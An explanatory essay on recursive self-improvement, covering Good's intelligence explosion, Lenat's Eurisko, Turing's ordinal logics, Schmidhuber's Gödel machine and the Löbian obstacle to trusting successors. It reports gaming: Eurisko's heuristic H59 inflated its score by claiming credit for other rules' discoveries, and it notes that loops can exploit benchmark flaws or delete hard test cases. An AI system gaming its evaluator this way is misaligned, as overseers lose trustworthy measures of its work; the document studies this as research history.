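# Recursive self-improvement in AI, and whether humans could reach it without computers

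## The argument and its two claims

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. The system may be a single computer program or a whole research laboratory, including its staff and machines. Most writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence (AI), partly because software is easy to inspect, copy and change, and partly because AI programs already do some of the work of AI research. If such a program helped people build a better one, and the better one helped more, progress could accelerate.

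This idea leads to two claims. The first is that a tool can change itself when it meets a problem beyond its limits, and if it also gets better at changing itself, it may keep improving without being limited by human ability. The second is that humans without computers may be unable to reach this point, either in their own minds or in a machine they design. The first claim has a long literature and clearly descends from a 1965 paper, but the second is much harder to trace.

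### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument descends from the mathematician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations omit this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

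Good's argument is short and relies largely on his definition. He stipulates a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task, including design. Real programs have uneven abilities. A program that plays chess better than any grandmaster may be unable to design anything, in which case Good's argument does not apply to it.

In Good's argument, machines build the later machines, but humans have to build the first ultraintelligent one. He believed this would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

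The weakest step in the argument is the one from "better machines" to an explosion. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, each gain half the size of the last, then every machine designs a better one forever but none reaches 120. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, but he needs an assumption about returns to rule this case out, and he doesn't supply one. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, finds it spelled out in the work of the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. If that holds, a first AI that can make a slightly better one leads by induction to superintelligence after enough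 generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, opens his own analysis with Good's paragraph under the heading "Growth Rates of Cognitive Reinvestment", which refers to the same question of how much more intelligence results from using intelligence to increase it.

Design must also be the slow part. If a new machine takes a day to design and two years to manufacture, a cleverer designer saves very little time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past human level, points out that digital researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to wait for their experiments, and that nobody can speed up chip manufacture without limit.

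Three years before the famous paper, Good (1962) described the mechanism in more everyday terms in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then, for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. The next step was to educate this machine, "teach it its own construction", and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He guessed the date would be 1978. That error is evidence against his view of how hard the first machine would be to build, but it doesn't settle what such a machine would do once built.

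### Six steps, and why the last one matters

The claim about tools has six parts, and a tool may fail at any of them:

1. The tool meets a problem that it cannot solve.
2. It detects the failure.
3. The cause lies in something that the tool can change.
4. It finds a change.
5. It can tell that the change helps.
6. The changed tool is better at the earlier steps.

A small example with invented figures shows what the last step adds. Suppose a program plans a delivery van's round of forty stops. It starts from a random order, moves two stops at a time, and keeps any move that shortens the route. At 212 kilometres it gets stuck, which it detects by counting ten thousand moves in a row without improvement. The program can rewrite the setting for how many stops it moves at a time, so it tries three, four and five on twenty stored rounds from earlier weeks. Three gives the shortest routes on average,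 so the program keeps that setting, and today's route drops to 198 kilometres.

That is self-improvement, and it includes all of the first five steps. But the program has improved only its planning, not its method of tuning. The next time it gets stuck, it will tune itself exactly as it did before, by trying the next three whole numbers on twenty stored rounds. Once it has found the best move size, it can't improve further until a programmer supplies the next idea.

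The process becomes recursive if the routine that rearranges stops also chooses the program's settings, searching through combinations of settings the same way it searches through orders of stops. Any improvement to the routine then makes it better at choosing settings, and better settings improve the routine again.

It may still stop quite soon, because the program has only a handful of settings. Yampolskiy describes a similar case, in which a program that rewrites other programs to run faster is applied to its own source code. To use his illustrative figures, it might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. So a process can be recursive and still have a low limit on its total gains. Whether gains grow or shrink from round to round is a separate question, which economists of AI study through the returns to research, meaning the number of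 times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Recent writers mostly draw the line where the example does. The defining test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Yampolskiy requires a system to get "better at getting better". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Yudkowsky, who in 2001 and 2007 used the term "seed AI" for a program built to improve itself, and separated a growing capacity to improve from gains on a task.

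*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version in later work and later improvement. The revised version might also be better at making improvements, but the paper treats this as the appeal of the process, not a requirement. The looser definition is useful for classifying experiments, but it includes systems whose hundredth improvement is no easier than the first, and those systems do not support Good's argument.

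Yampolskiy is also stricter than most about what counts as recursive improvement. He argues that a system that merely buys more memory does not qualify, because it has not become better at improving itself; it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Good's suggestion of a machine that improves itself "by becoming larger" fails that test. The distinction seems too sharp, since a larger machine can search through more designs in a day. But it still searches in the same way, and gains that come from spending alone stop when the money runs out.

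### What changes and what stays put

An improvement loop is one full round of noticing a limit, proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or rejecting it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorts the field partly by what these loops change, and most of the vocabulary comes from its categories.

Some systems change their weights, the numbers, normally set by training, that determine what a neural network does. Others keep the weights fixed and change the scaffold, the code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions (the survey calls it the harness). A system may also change the evaluator, which is whatever is used to judge whether a change is an improvement, such as a mathematical proof, a benchmark (a standard set of scored test tasks), a market or a person. Or a system may take on AI research as a whole, proposing hypotheses and running experiments,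 and the gains then spread across many systems instead of building up in one.

The fixed part is whatever the system cannot change. In the delivery program, it includes the rule that shorter is better and the twenty stored rounds. If the program could edit those rounds, it could raise its score by deleting the difficult ones. But a fixed part can also limit improvement. No amount of tuning will make this program account for the fact that customers also want their deliveries on time. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving system must carry some unchanging code, such as its goals or its checking module, from each version to the next. He compares such code to the stretches of DNA that related species share almost unaltered.

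It is easy to tell whether a change helps when the measure is a distance in kilometres, but nobody has an equivalent measure for general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem and count it among the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. A loop that optimises hard for a benchmark tends either to reach the top score or to exploit flaws in the test, and the score then no longer shows whether the next change helps. The researchers expect the loop might stall or get worse unless evaluation improves as fast as the system.

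Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. The term describes the result of recursive self-improvement rather than the mechanism, and writers describe takeoff by its speed, from decades down to months or less.

### Whose "self"?

Genewein and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as AI facilitating its own research and development, which yields better AI, which facilitates the research further. This is broader than a lone program editing its own code, which the word "self" might suggest. In a footnote, they add that "self" is purely structural and that "auto-improvement" would do as well. Their definition allows for people in the loop, and they argue that weak versions that include people are probably running already.

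Yampolskiy defines self-improvement more narrowly. When scientists use ever better software to build better AI, he calls it indirect recursive improvement rather than self-improvement, because the scientists "themselves remain unenhanced". The disagreement is mostly about whether the system is only the program, with humans as outside help, or the whole laboratory, with humans as components. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) offers a useful way around this disagreement with the concept of loop closure, the degree to which a system sets tasks, gets feedback, and selects and implements updates without outside intervention.

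In the wide sense, humanity may have been a recursively self-improving system since long before computers. Genewein and colleagues sort improvement into three mechanisms, each with a human parallel. Better code and chip designs correspond to genes, reusable results such as proofs, papers and software tools to culture, and division of labour among AI agents to human cooperation. Cooperation frees resources that a group can reinvest in more specialists. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt to survive. Because genes change slowly, they credit culture and cooperation with most of the recent growth in what humans can do. Writing and schooling make people better at producing knowledge, including knowledge about how to teach.

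### The claim about humans alone

No author seems to have stated outright that humans could not reach recursive self-improvement without computers. The claim combines remarks by several writers, none of whom defends all of it. Yampolskiy mentions critics who think that the process needs more-than-human ability to start, which he calls a kind of "Catch 22". He also lists advantages AI would have over human programmers: it takes no breaks, computers can copy it instantly, and its source code, unlike DNA, is quick to edit. These advantages give reason to expect that humans would be slower, but they don't show that humans would fail.

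"Humans alone", or unaided humans, means people with writing, instruments and institutions but no automatic computers. They could achieve recursive self-improvement in two senses. They could improve their own minds, with cleverer people finding ways to make people cleverer still, or they could design a machine that improves itself. Achieving one would not necessarily lead to the other.

For either achievement, the claim has three readings of very different strength:

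- Unaided humans could never do it in principle, however long they had.
- They could do it in principle, but not in any practical time.
- They could do it, but only by first building computers.

It is hard to defend the claim that machine intelligence could never improve itself recursively without computers, because a person with pencil and paper can follow a program's instructions one at a time. The obstacles seem to be time and error rather than impossibility. To defend the same claim about human minds, someone would have to show that no method of breeding, training or medicine could make people more intelligent and therefore better at raising intelligence further.

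If the claim is about practical time, it depends on rates. A human generation takes decades and a new researcher takes years to train, but Genewein and colleagues think it likely that a computing centre could start about twenty times more copies of an artificial researcher within hours, or within weeks if it had to install new hardware. Because knowledge accumulates while brains stay the same, a newcomer might also eventually need more than a working life to reach the frontier. Specialisation eases this problem because nobody has to learn everything, but specialists must spend more of their time coordinating.

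The reading that puts computers first fits history best, and it also weakens the claim the most. The people who designed the first automatic computers had none to work with. If computers are a necessary stage, unaided humans have already reached it, and the claim is only that they could not have skipped it. Good's position in 1965 is compatible with this reading. He wrote from a computer laboratory, took computers for granted, and expected humans to build the first ultraintelligent machine.

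He was bolder about human minds than the claim allows. In the 1962 essay, he wrote that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development in the arts and sciences would lie with "specially bred men and women". He thought there was probably no such ceiling, and that if there was, it might last only until the specially bred geniuses attacked the problem.

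## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules and stalled

Eurisko was a program that could write, score and delete the heuristics that guided its work. Heuristics are rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976, and by 1982 it had won two national tournaments of a war game. Some of its heuristics were for finding better heuristics, so Eurisko is an early test of the claim that a tool may keep getting better at changing itself.

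### Why AM ran out of discoveries

Eurisko grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), the subject of Lenat's doctoral thesis. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections of objects, and 243 heuristics for exploring them. One heuristic was to find examples of any new concept. Another was to generalize any concept that had few examples. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist Johnson (1984), describes how AM started with the union of two sets and reached addition, then multiplication. AM derived divisors from multiplication using a heuristic about inverses, then used one about extreme cases to pick out the numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes.

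After about 200 discoveries, AM's output got much worse. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10, and it began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets. AM had moved on to number theory and couldn't write new ones. Johnson reports that Lenat checked this by adding a few by hand, and the share of good concepts rose, but only slightly. So his diagnosis was probably right but incomplete. Of the six steps a self-improving tool has to complete, AM failed at the third, because it couldn't change what was causing its trouble.

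The seemingly easy remedy was to make heuristics one more subject for the program to explore, by applying the old heuristics to each other. But Lenat admits in *EURISKO* (1983) that time after time "the results were terrible".

### Why the first new rules were useless

Lenat eventually traced the trouble to the way his programs stored what they knew. AM defined each concept by a short test in the programming language Lisp. Its test for a "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that every member was also a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "Set" with "List" in the code. This gave a list of lists, which happened to be a meaningful concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that blind edits like this often produced real concepts. But as AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits worked much less often.

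Blind changes worked worse on heuristics from the start. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, many of these parts ran to more than a page of Lisp, and a blind change to that much code nearly always breaks it.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), put representation at the centre of their account of AM, which led them to ask where the meaning of such a program's discoveries "really resides". A few lines of Lisp that pick out numbers with two divisors are a great discovery only to a reader who already knows what primes are for. Lenat had similarly conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because he had given the program the concept of a bag, a collection that can hold the same item twice, and bags are the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic.

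The second diagnosis implies that letting AM edit its own rules would not have been enough, because the rules also needed a form in which a small edit usually gives another sensible rule. Lenat gave them that form by splitting their IF and THEN parts into dozens of narrow slots. Many rules ended by printing something, for instance, so he created a slot for printing commands and moved them there. Over six years, the average piece of code in a heuristic's slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko began to produce worthwhile heuristics.

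### One change, step by step

Eurisko stored heuristics as the same kind of record as numbers or spaceships, so any heuristic could work on any other. Each record had a score from 0 to 1,000, called its Worth, which rose or fell with its results. The program kept possible jobs on ranked lists. It took the top job, looked up the heuristics that might help, ran them and recorded what happened.

Lenat follows one such job from beginning to end. It concerns a heuristic labelled H12:

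1. H12 had run many times. Another heuristic recommended trying to generalise any operation with a long record of success, and it put that job on a list.
2. When the job came up, a further heuristic looked at H12's quick test, a cheap check of whether the rule might apply. The test joined its conditions with AND. The heuristic made a new version of H12 with OR in its place.
3. Eurisko tried the new version. It passed the quick test much more often, but it turned out to be relevant no more often than before, and it saved no time.
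4. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Another forbade generalising the quick test at all, and another forbade changing the main connective in any slot.
5. Most of these were too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and kept detailed records of how it did. The ban on replacing AND with OR became permanent, as did a variant of the ban on generalising quick tests.

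This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, since the rules Eurisko kept affected how it edited other rules. But the gain was small, because H12 ended up as it began and the program had learned only to avoid one bad edit. Lenat also observes that testing a rule takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to produce and test a dozen concepts to judge the rule.

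### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous results came from Trillion Credit Squadron, a version of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of warships, and the fleets then fight. Tactics matter little, so the better design usually wins. A fleet can have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 parameters, so nobody can try every design. The game's designers had modelled it on a computer and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships.

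Lenat, who had never played the game, entered 146 concepts by hand, from armour to missiles, and gave Eurisko a respectable starting fleet close to the one the designers favoured. Eurisko varied the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser and proposed several rules that might explain the difference. It then checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one held up, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then simulated battles between them.

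After some 10,000 battles, by Johnson's count, the fleet looked nothing like the original. Most entrants in July 1981 brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missiles. In a typical battle it lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only 5, but after four exchanges it had 46 left and the enemy had one.

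Part of the design came from an accident in one simulation, where a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side and nothing could hit it, round after round. Eurisko made a tiny, agile ship of that kind a standard part of the fleet. It later added an odd, slow ship whose only use was to destroy any similar boat an enemy might bring.

Eurisko won in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, for example by banning repairs to damaged ships, and it won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly very fast, unarmoured ships. The second win is the better evidence of learning. The final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, which Lenat told Johnson would not have been enough time in the first year. But Eurisko still had general rules from that year, such as one recommending designs that are nearly but not quite extreme. After the second win, the organisers said they would end the tournaments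 if Eurisko won a third time, and Lenat withdrew.

Eurisko mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat accepted that little of this would apply to a real navy. He thought the program's lack of common sense was an advantage, because human players copied what works in real warfare.

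Some people were developing similar fleets, however, and a less extreme one came second in 1981. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, wrote that ships he called "Rocks" had won the first year's tournaments, contrary to many expectations, and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. He may have been referring partly to Eurisko's win, but he wrote of tournaments in the plural.

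Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and he thought neither could have won alone. The program came up with all the innovative designs, but about every 12 hours of running time he went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. The split is his guess, and only a run without him could show how far Eurisko would have got.

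### The heuristic that took credit

Eurisko judged fleets by simulated battles, whose results the fleets couldn't edit, but it judged heuristics by their Worth, a number stored in a record that other heuristics could edit. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly gained almost the highest Worth possible. Lenat was excited and watched it closely to find out why. He found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

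This is an early case of a self-modifying system corrupting its own evaluator. Nobody had designed H59 to cheat, but Eurisko produced many rules and favoured those with high scores, and a rule could very easily get a high score by putting its name on other rules' work. Lenat found the trick hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to the program's code and could have changed any safeguard he put there. He finally set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Requiring a proof that each rule was useful would make cheating much harder than relying on scores, but few people could write such a proof for a rule of thumb.

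Another heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and that Eurisko should delete them. It was machine-written itself, so it was among the first Eurisko deleted, and the deletions stopped. Lenat called this lucky.

Eurisko did worst when modifying its own code. Lenat had stored its main control loop as editable records so that the program could improve it, but every attempt introduced bugs. It did a little better with smaller pieces. It found that one Lisp test of equality was a stricter and faster version of another, and it swapped the two in various parts of its code. A few swaps helped, but most were useless or harmful. Lenat concluded that a large program is so finely balanced that a random change will probably cause an error. Language-model agents reduce this problem by drawing on the vast amount of working code in their training data.

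### Where the loop failed

Eurisko got past the step that had stopped AM because it could change its own heuristics, and it often found changes worth trying. It was much worse at telling whether a new heuristic helped. H59 shows how badly its scoring could go wrong, and Lenat compensated by hand every morning.

The last of the six steps, in which the changed tool gets better at the earlier ones, also went badly in mathematics, where AM had got stuck. In about 500 hours of mathematical work, Eurisko found 200 interesting concepts, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. But it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, which were what AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had left little to find there, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

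Heuristics clearly helped elsewhere. In a simulation of biological evolution, organisms hardly improved under random mutation but improved quickly once heuristics steered the mutations, for example by making an animal's fur both thicker and whiter. Recursive self-improvement requires a program not only to have good heuristics but also to get better at finding them, and the biggest improvement of that kind came from the slots, most of which Lenat and his colleagues had to work out themselves.

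Eurisko's stall is less well documented than AM's, since there is no falling percentage to show it. In 1983 Lenat was still optimistic and planned to concentrate on designing three-dimensional computer chips, where Eurisko had already produced a simple device that computed two logical functions at once. By the mid-1980s he had concluded that learning programs were hard to scale up without a large base of real-world knowledge. To supply that knowledge, he turned to Cyc, a project he had originally intended as an aid to Eurisko.

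### Later verdicts and the recovered code

Before language-model agents began rewriting their own code, Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, a remark that partly reflects how little competition there was. *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, found essentially no follow-up work. The main exception was Ken Haase of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who reimplemented Eurisko as a program called Cyrano and claimed to have improved on it, which Yudkowsky disputed. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but that no automated super-mathematicians had followed. He credited Lenat with trying to explain why, which he considered unusual in AI research.

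The computer scientist Tom Dietterich was harsher in 1987, calling AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and why it failed. The objection also applies to Lenat's diagnoses. Lenat himself called part of his argument circular, because he explained the behaviour of AM and Eurisko using criteria he had drawn from the same two programs.

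Outsiders could not easily check this, because Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer found the code for AM and Eurisko in an archive of old Stanford files, where a password had protected it during his lifetime. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes the discovery and reports that another user has since run Eurisko "with almost no changes". Running the code doesn't reproduce the tournament fleets, which also depended on Lenat's daily pruning. But someone could now test Lenat's estimate of how much he contributed to the win by having Eurisko design a fleet without anyone pruning its rules.

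## Formal systems that extend themselves, and the limits they cannot remove

Eurisko kept the rules that scored well, and one of them scored well by assigning itself credit for other rules' work. A stricter design would keep a change only after proving that it helps. Formal logic is useful for studying such a design because logicians can state exactly what a system cannot do and what happens when they extend it.

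A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that if a consistent system covers basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms, there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

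### Turing's growing systems

Alan Turing worked out a natural response in his doctoral thesis, which he published in 1939. Let T be a consistent system, and let Con(T) be the arithmetical statement that T is consistent. T cannot prove Con(T), but anyone who accepts T's axioms has good reason to accept Con(T) too, and can add it as an axiom. The larger system can't prove its own consistency either, so the same step applies again:

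T₀ = T, and Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ)

Each system proves something that the one before it could not. The system T_ω comes after all the finite stages and contains every axiom added in them. The next system, T_ω+1, adds Con(T_ω). The symbol ω is an ordinal, a number that marks a place in an order, and it stands for the first place after all the whole numbers. Turing called his growing systems ordinal logics.

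This is a very clear example of changing a system to get past a limit, but at the finite stages it is not recursive improvement in the strict sense, because the rule for choosing the next axiom is the same at stage 1,000 as at stage 1. The reason for trusting the new axiom also comes from outside the system. If T were inconsistent, the same rule would add a false axiom.

Turing's main result concerns statements that every whole number passes some test that a program can carry out on any single number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is one example. Turing proved that every true statement of this kind is a theorem at stage ω+1 of some suitable sequence. Extending a system for long enough therefore seems to get around Gödel's theorem for this whole class.

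### Why the result gives so little

Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value". The problem is the word "suitable". To write Con(T_ω) in the language of arithmetic, someone has to describe an infinite list of axioms with a finite rule. Many rules describe the same list, and what T_ω+1 can prove depends on which one they choose. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains that Turing's proof doesn't draw on the content of the consistency statements. It builds the truth of the target statement into an odd description of the axioms, and nobody could tell what accepting the resulting system commits them to without already knowing whether the statement is true.

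The logician Georg Kreisel found a simpler version of the same trick, which uses an unusual ordering of the whole numbers instead of consistency statements. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (Beklemishev and Pakhomov, 2024) sets it out in full. The ordering depends on testing the even numbers one at a time for Goldbach's conjecture. The whole numbers stay in their usual order as long as none fails, but if one fails, all the numbers after that point go in reverse. If the conjecture is true, the ordering is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it is false, the reversed part runs downwards for ever and has no first member. Anyone who assumes that every collection of numbers has a first member in this ordering can therefore prove Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines, but they can justify the assumption only by knowing that the conjecture is true.

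Turing suggested using only a few standard ways of describing the stages. The stages are then no longer guaranteed to reach every true statement, but they can be used to measure a theory's strength. Ulf Schmerl later used such a description to measure the strength of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. *Turing-Taylor expansions for arithmetic theories* (2014) reports that he obtained the ordinal ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^ω^ω and so on. Nobody has found a general definition that separates natural descriptions from contrived ones. Beklemishev and Pakhomov tried one based on very simple computing devices and concluded that it does not achieve this.

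Mathematicians face a similar choice when they extend their axioms. The standard axioms of set theory leave many central questions open, such as the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, and set theorists have proposed many additional axioms. According to Walsh, the axioms that arise naturally can always be ranked in a single order of strength, while artificial ones sometimes can't, and explaining the difference is a major open problem. So people can extend a formal system well beyond its original limits without computers, but they rely on judgement that nobody has yet turned into a rule.

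### The Gödel machine

Turing's sequence changes what a system can prove. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that uses proofs to decide whether to rewrite itself. Its initial software has two main parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning program. A proof searcher runs alongside it and works through short programs that write proofs.

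The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the resources that computations use and what the designer knows about the environment. Another axiom defines the utility function, a formula for how well the machine is doing. Schmidhuber's usual choice is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

The searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

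utility of running this rewrite now > utility of leaving the program alone and searching on

When the machine finds such a pair and enough time remains, it runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the searcher. It may also replace the utility function, but only if the new one counts as an improvement under the old one.

The rewrites are optimal because the right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of searching on, accounts for every better rewrite that the searcher would have found later. The machine therefore doesn't take a small gain now if waiting would be worth more. Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, running an accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for another.

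This claim is weaker than it may sound, because it follows almost directly from the condition for accepting a rewrite. It doesn't imply that the machine will become good at anything. A Gödel machine that never finds a proof never changes, and it still satisfies the theorem. "Better" also means only better by the utility function. Schmidhuber points out that if repeating one simple action forever is most rewarding, the machine may delete its own proof searcher.

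### A toy rewrite

Suppose a Gödel machine has 10,000 seconds left to run. Every second it receives a whole number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely, and it earns a point if it reports the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to that number before the next one arrives. Its solver adds them one at a time and does 500 additions a second, so it succeeds on numbers up to 500. It earns about half a point a second, or about 5,000 points in all.

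The searcher tries a rewrite that replaces the repeated addition with the formula n(n + 1)/2. A proof of the target theorem could go as follows:

1. The axioms of arithmetic imply that the formula gives the right sum for every n.
2. The hardware axioms imply that an addition, a multiplication and a halving take far less than a second, and that installing the new code also fits between two arrivals.
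3. The environment axioms imply that the new solver will answer every number in time and earn 10,000 points.
4. No program can earn more than one point a second, so no later rewrite could do better.
5. Finding another proof takes at least a second, and each second of delay costs half a point on average.

The machine then installs the formula. Steps 4 and 5 are easy here only because the example has a known maximum score. In most real tasks, proving that nothing better is worth waiting for would be much harder than proving that the new code is faster.

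This rewrite improves the solver but not the proof searcher, so the machine is no better at finding its next improvement. Schmidhuber also gives a recursive example, in which the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The change takes very little time compared with the machine's lifetime, and every later search benefits.

### Why proofs rarely arrive

The machine needs axioms that correctly describe its environment, and for most tasks nobody can write them. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can include probability theory, so the machine can reason about uncertain environments. That helps with dice and sensor noise, but it doesn't provide a formula for whether readers will like a new translation program's translations.

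Even with good axioms, the search can take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of its running time. If the programming language has 64 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁶. The searcher would then need about 10³⁶ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, to find a proof that this program could write in one second. The search is optimal only in a technical sense that ignores constant factors such as this one. The machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would have to use the original, slow searcher to find the first such rewrite.

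Schmidhuber argues that if no proof of a change's usefulness exists, humans couldn't do much about it either. This seems wrong, since people adopt most improvements because they worked when someone tried them. Nobody proved that Eurisko's fleets would win. Schmidhuber classes Eurisko with methods that rely on such experience. He is right that these methods offer no guarantee, but they can be used in the many cases where no proof is available. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly notes that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from systems based on logic to systems that learn from statistics. Later self-modifying programs also moved away from proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests changes instead of proving them useful.

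### Trusting a successor

Proof has a further problem that faster computers would not solve. Suppose a program uses a formal system T and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. Before building a faster successor that follows the same rule, the program needs a general proof that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe. It can't check every future action in advance, because the successor is meant to work out things that the program has not.

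A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true", then T can already prove X. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then X is true."

1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it proves X.
2. T can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves X".
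3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves X, then X is true". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then X is true", which is L.
4. So T proves L and, by step 1, it proves X.

Gödel's result about consistency is a special case. If X is the statement 0 = 1, then "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1.

Let X be "this action is safe". If T could prove that all of its successor's conclusions are true, that proof would cover every action, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove its own proofs of a statement reliable only if it can already prove the statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 for a chain of agents, each of which must prove that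 building the next one achieves a goal. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle, and they call programs that approve successors like themselves in a repeating pattern *tiling agents*.

The obstacle also affects programs that rewrite themselves. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that such a program can't even confirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. Justifying a switch to Schmidhuber's faster proof searcher seems to require this confirmation. A faster searcher brings later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good, and the machine would have to rely on its future proofs being sound to conclude that they are.

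There are several ways around this limit, each with a drawback. The simplest is for the successor to use a weaker system. A program that has Con(T) as an axiom can prove that whatever its successor proves in T is true, at least for claims that something bad will never happen. But each successor must use a weaker system than the one before, so the chain moves down Turing's sequence, and if it starts at a finite stage it eventually reaches the bottom.

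*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original program then has to approve particular conclusions instead of everything the successor might ever conclude. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean preventing it from rewriting certain parts of its code.

Other approaches change the reasoning itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and proposes two replacements that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimates that a program may withdraw when it learns more. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to these, so a program might be able to trust its own estimates, though without certainty. People trust their own future judgement with much less than certainty, so the theorem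 is an obstacle to relying on proof alone, and much less of one to self-improvement in general.

### Which limits give way

A system that modifies itself can remove limits that come from a poor algorithm, as the toy machine did when it stopped adding numbers one by one. It can also add a missing axiom, if it has some good reason to accept that axiom. This closes the old gap, but the enlarged system will have new ones.

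Improvements usually push back limits of time and memory without removing them. If the work doubles with every item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. A better algorithm may change that rate of growth, but computer scientists believe, though they have not proved, that many problems have no fast algorithm.

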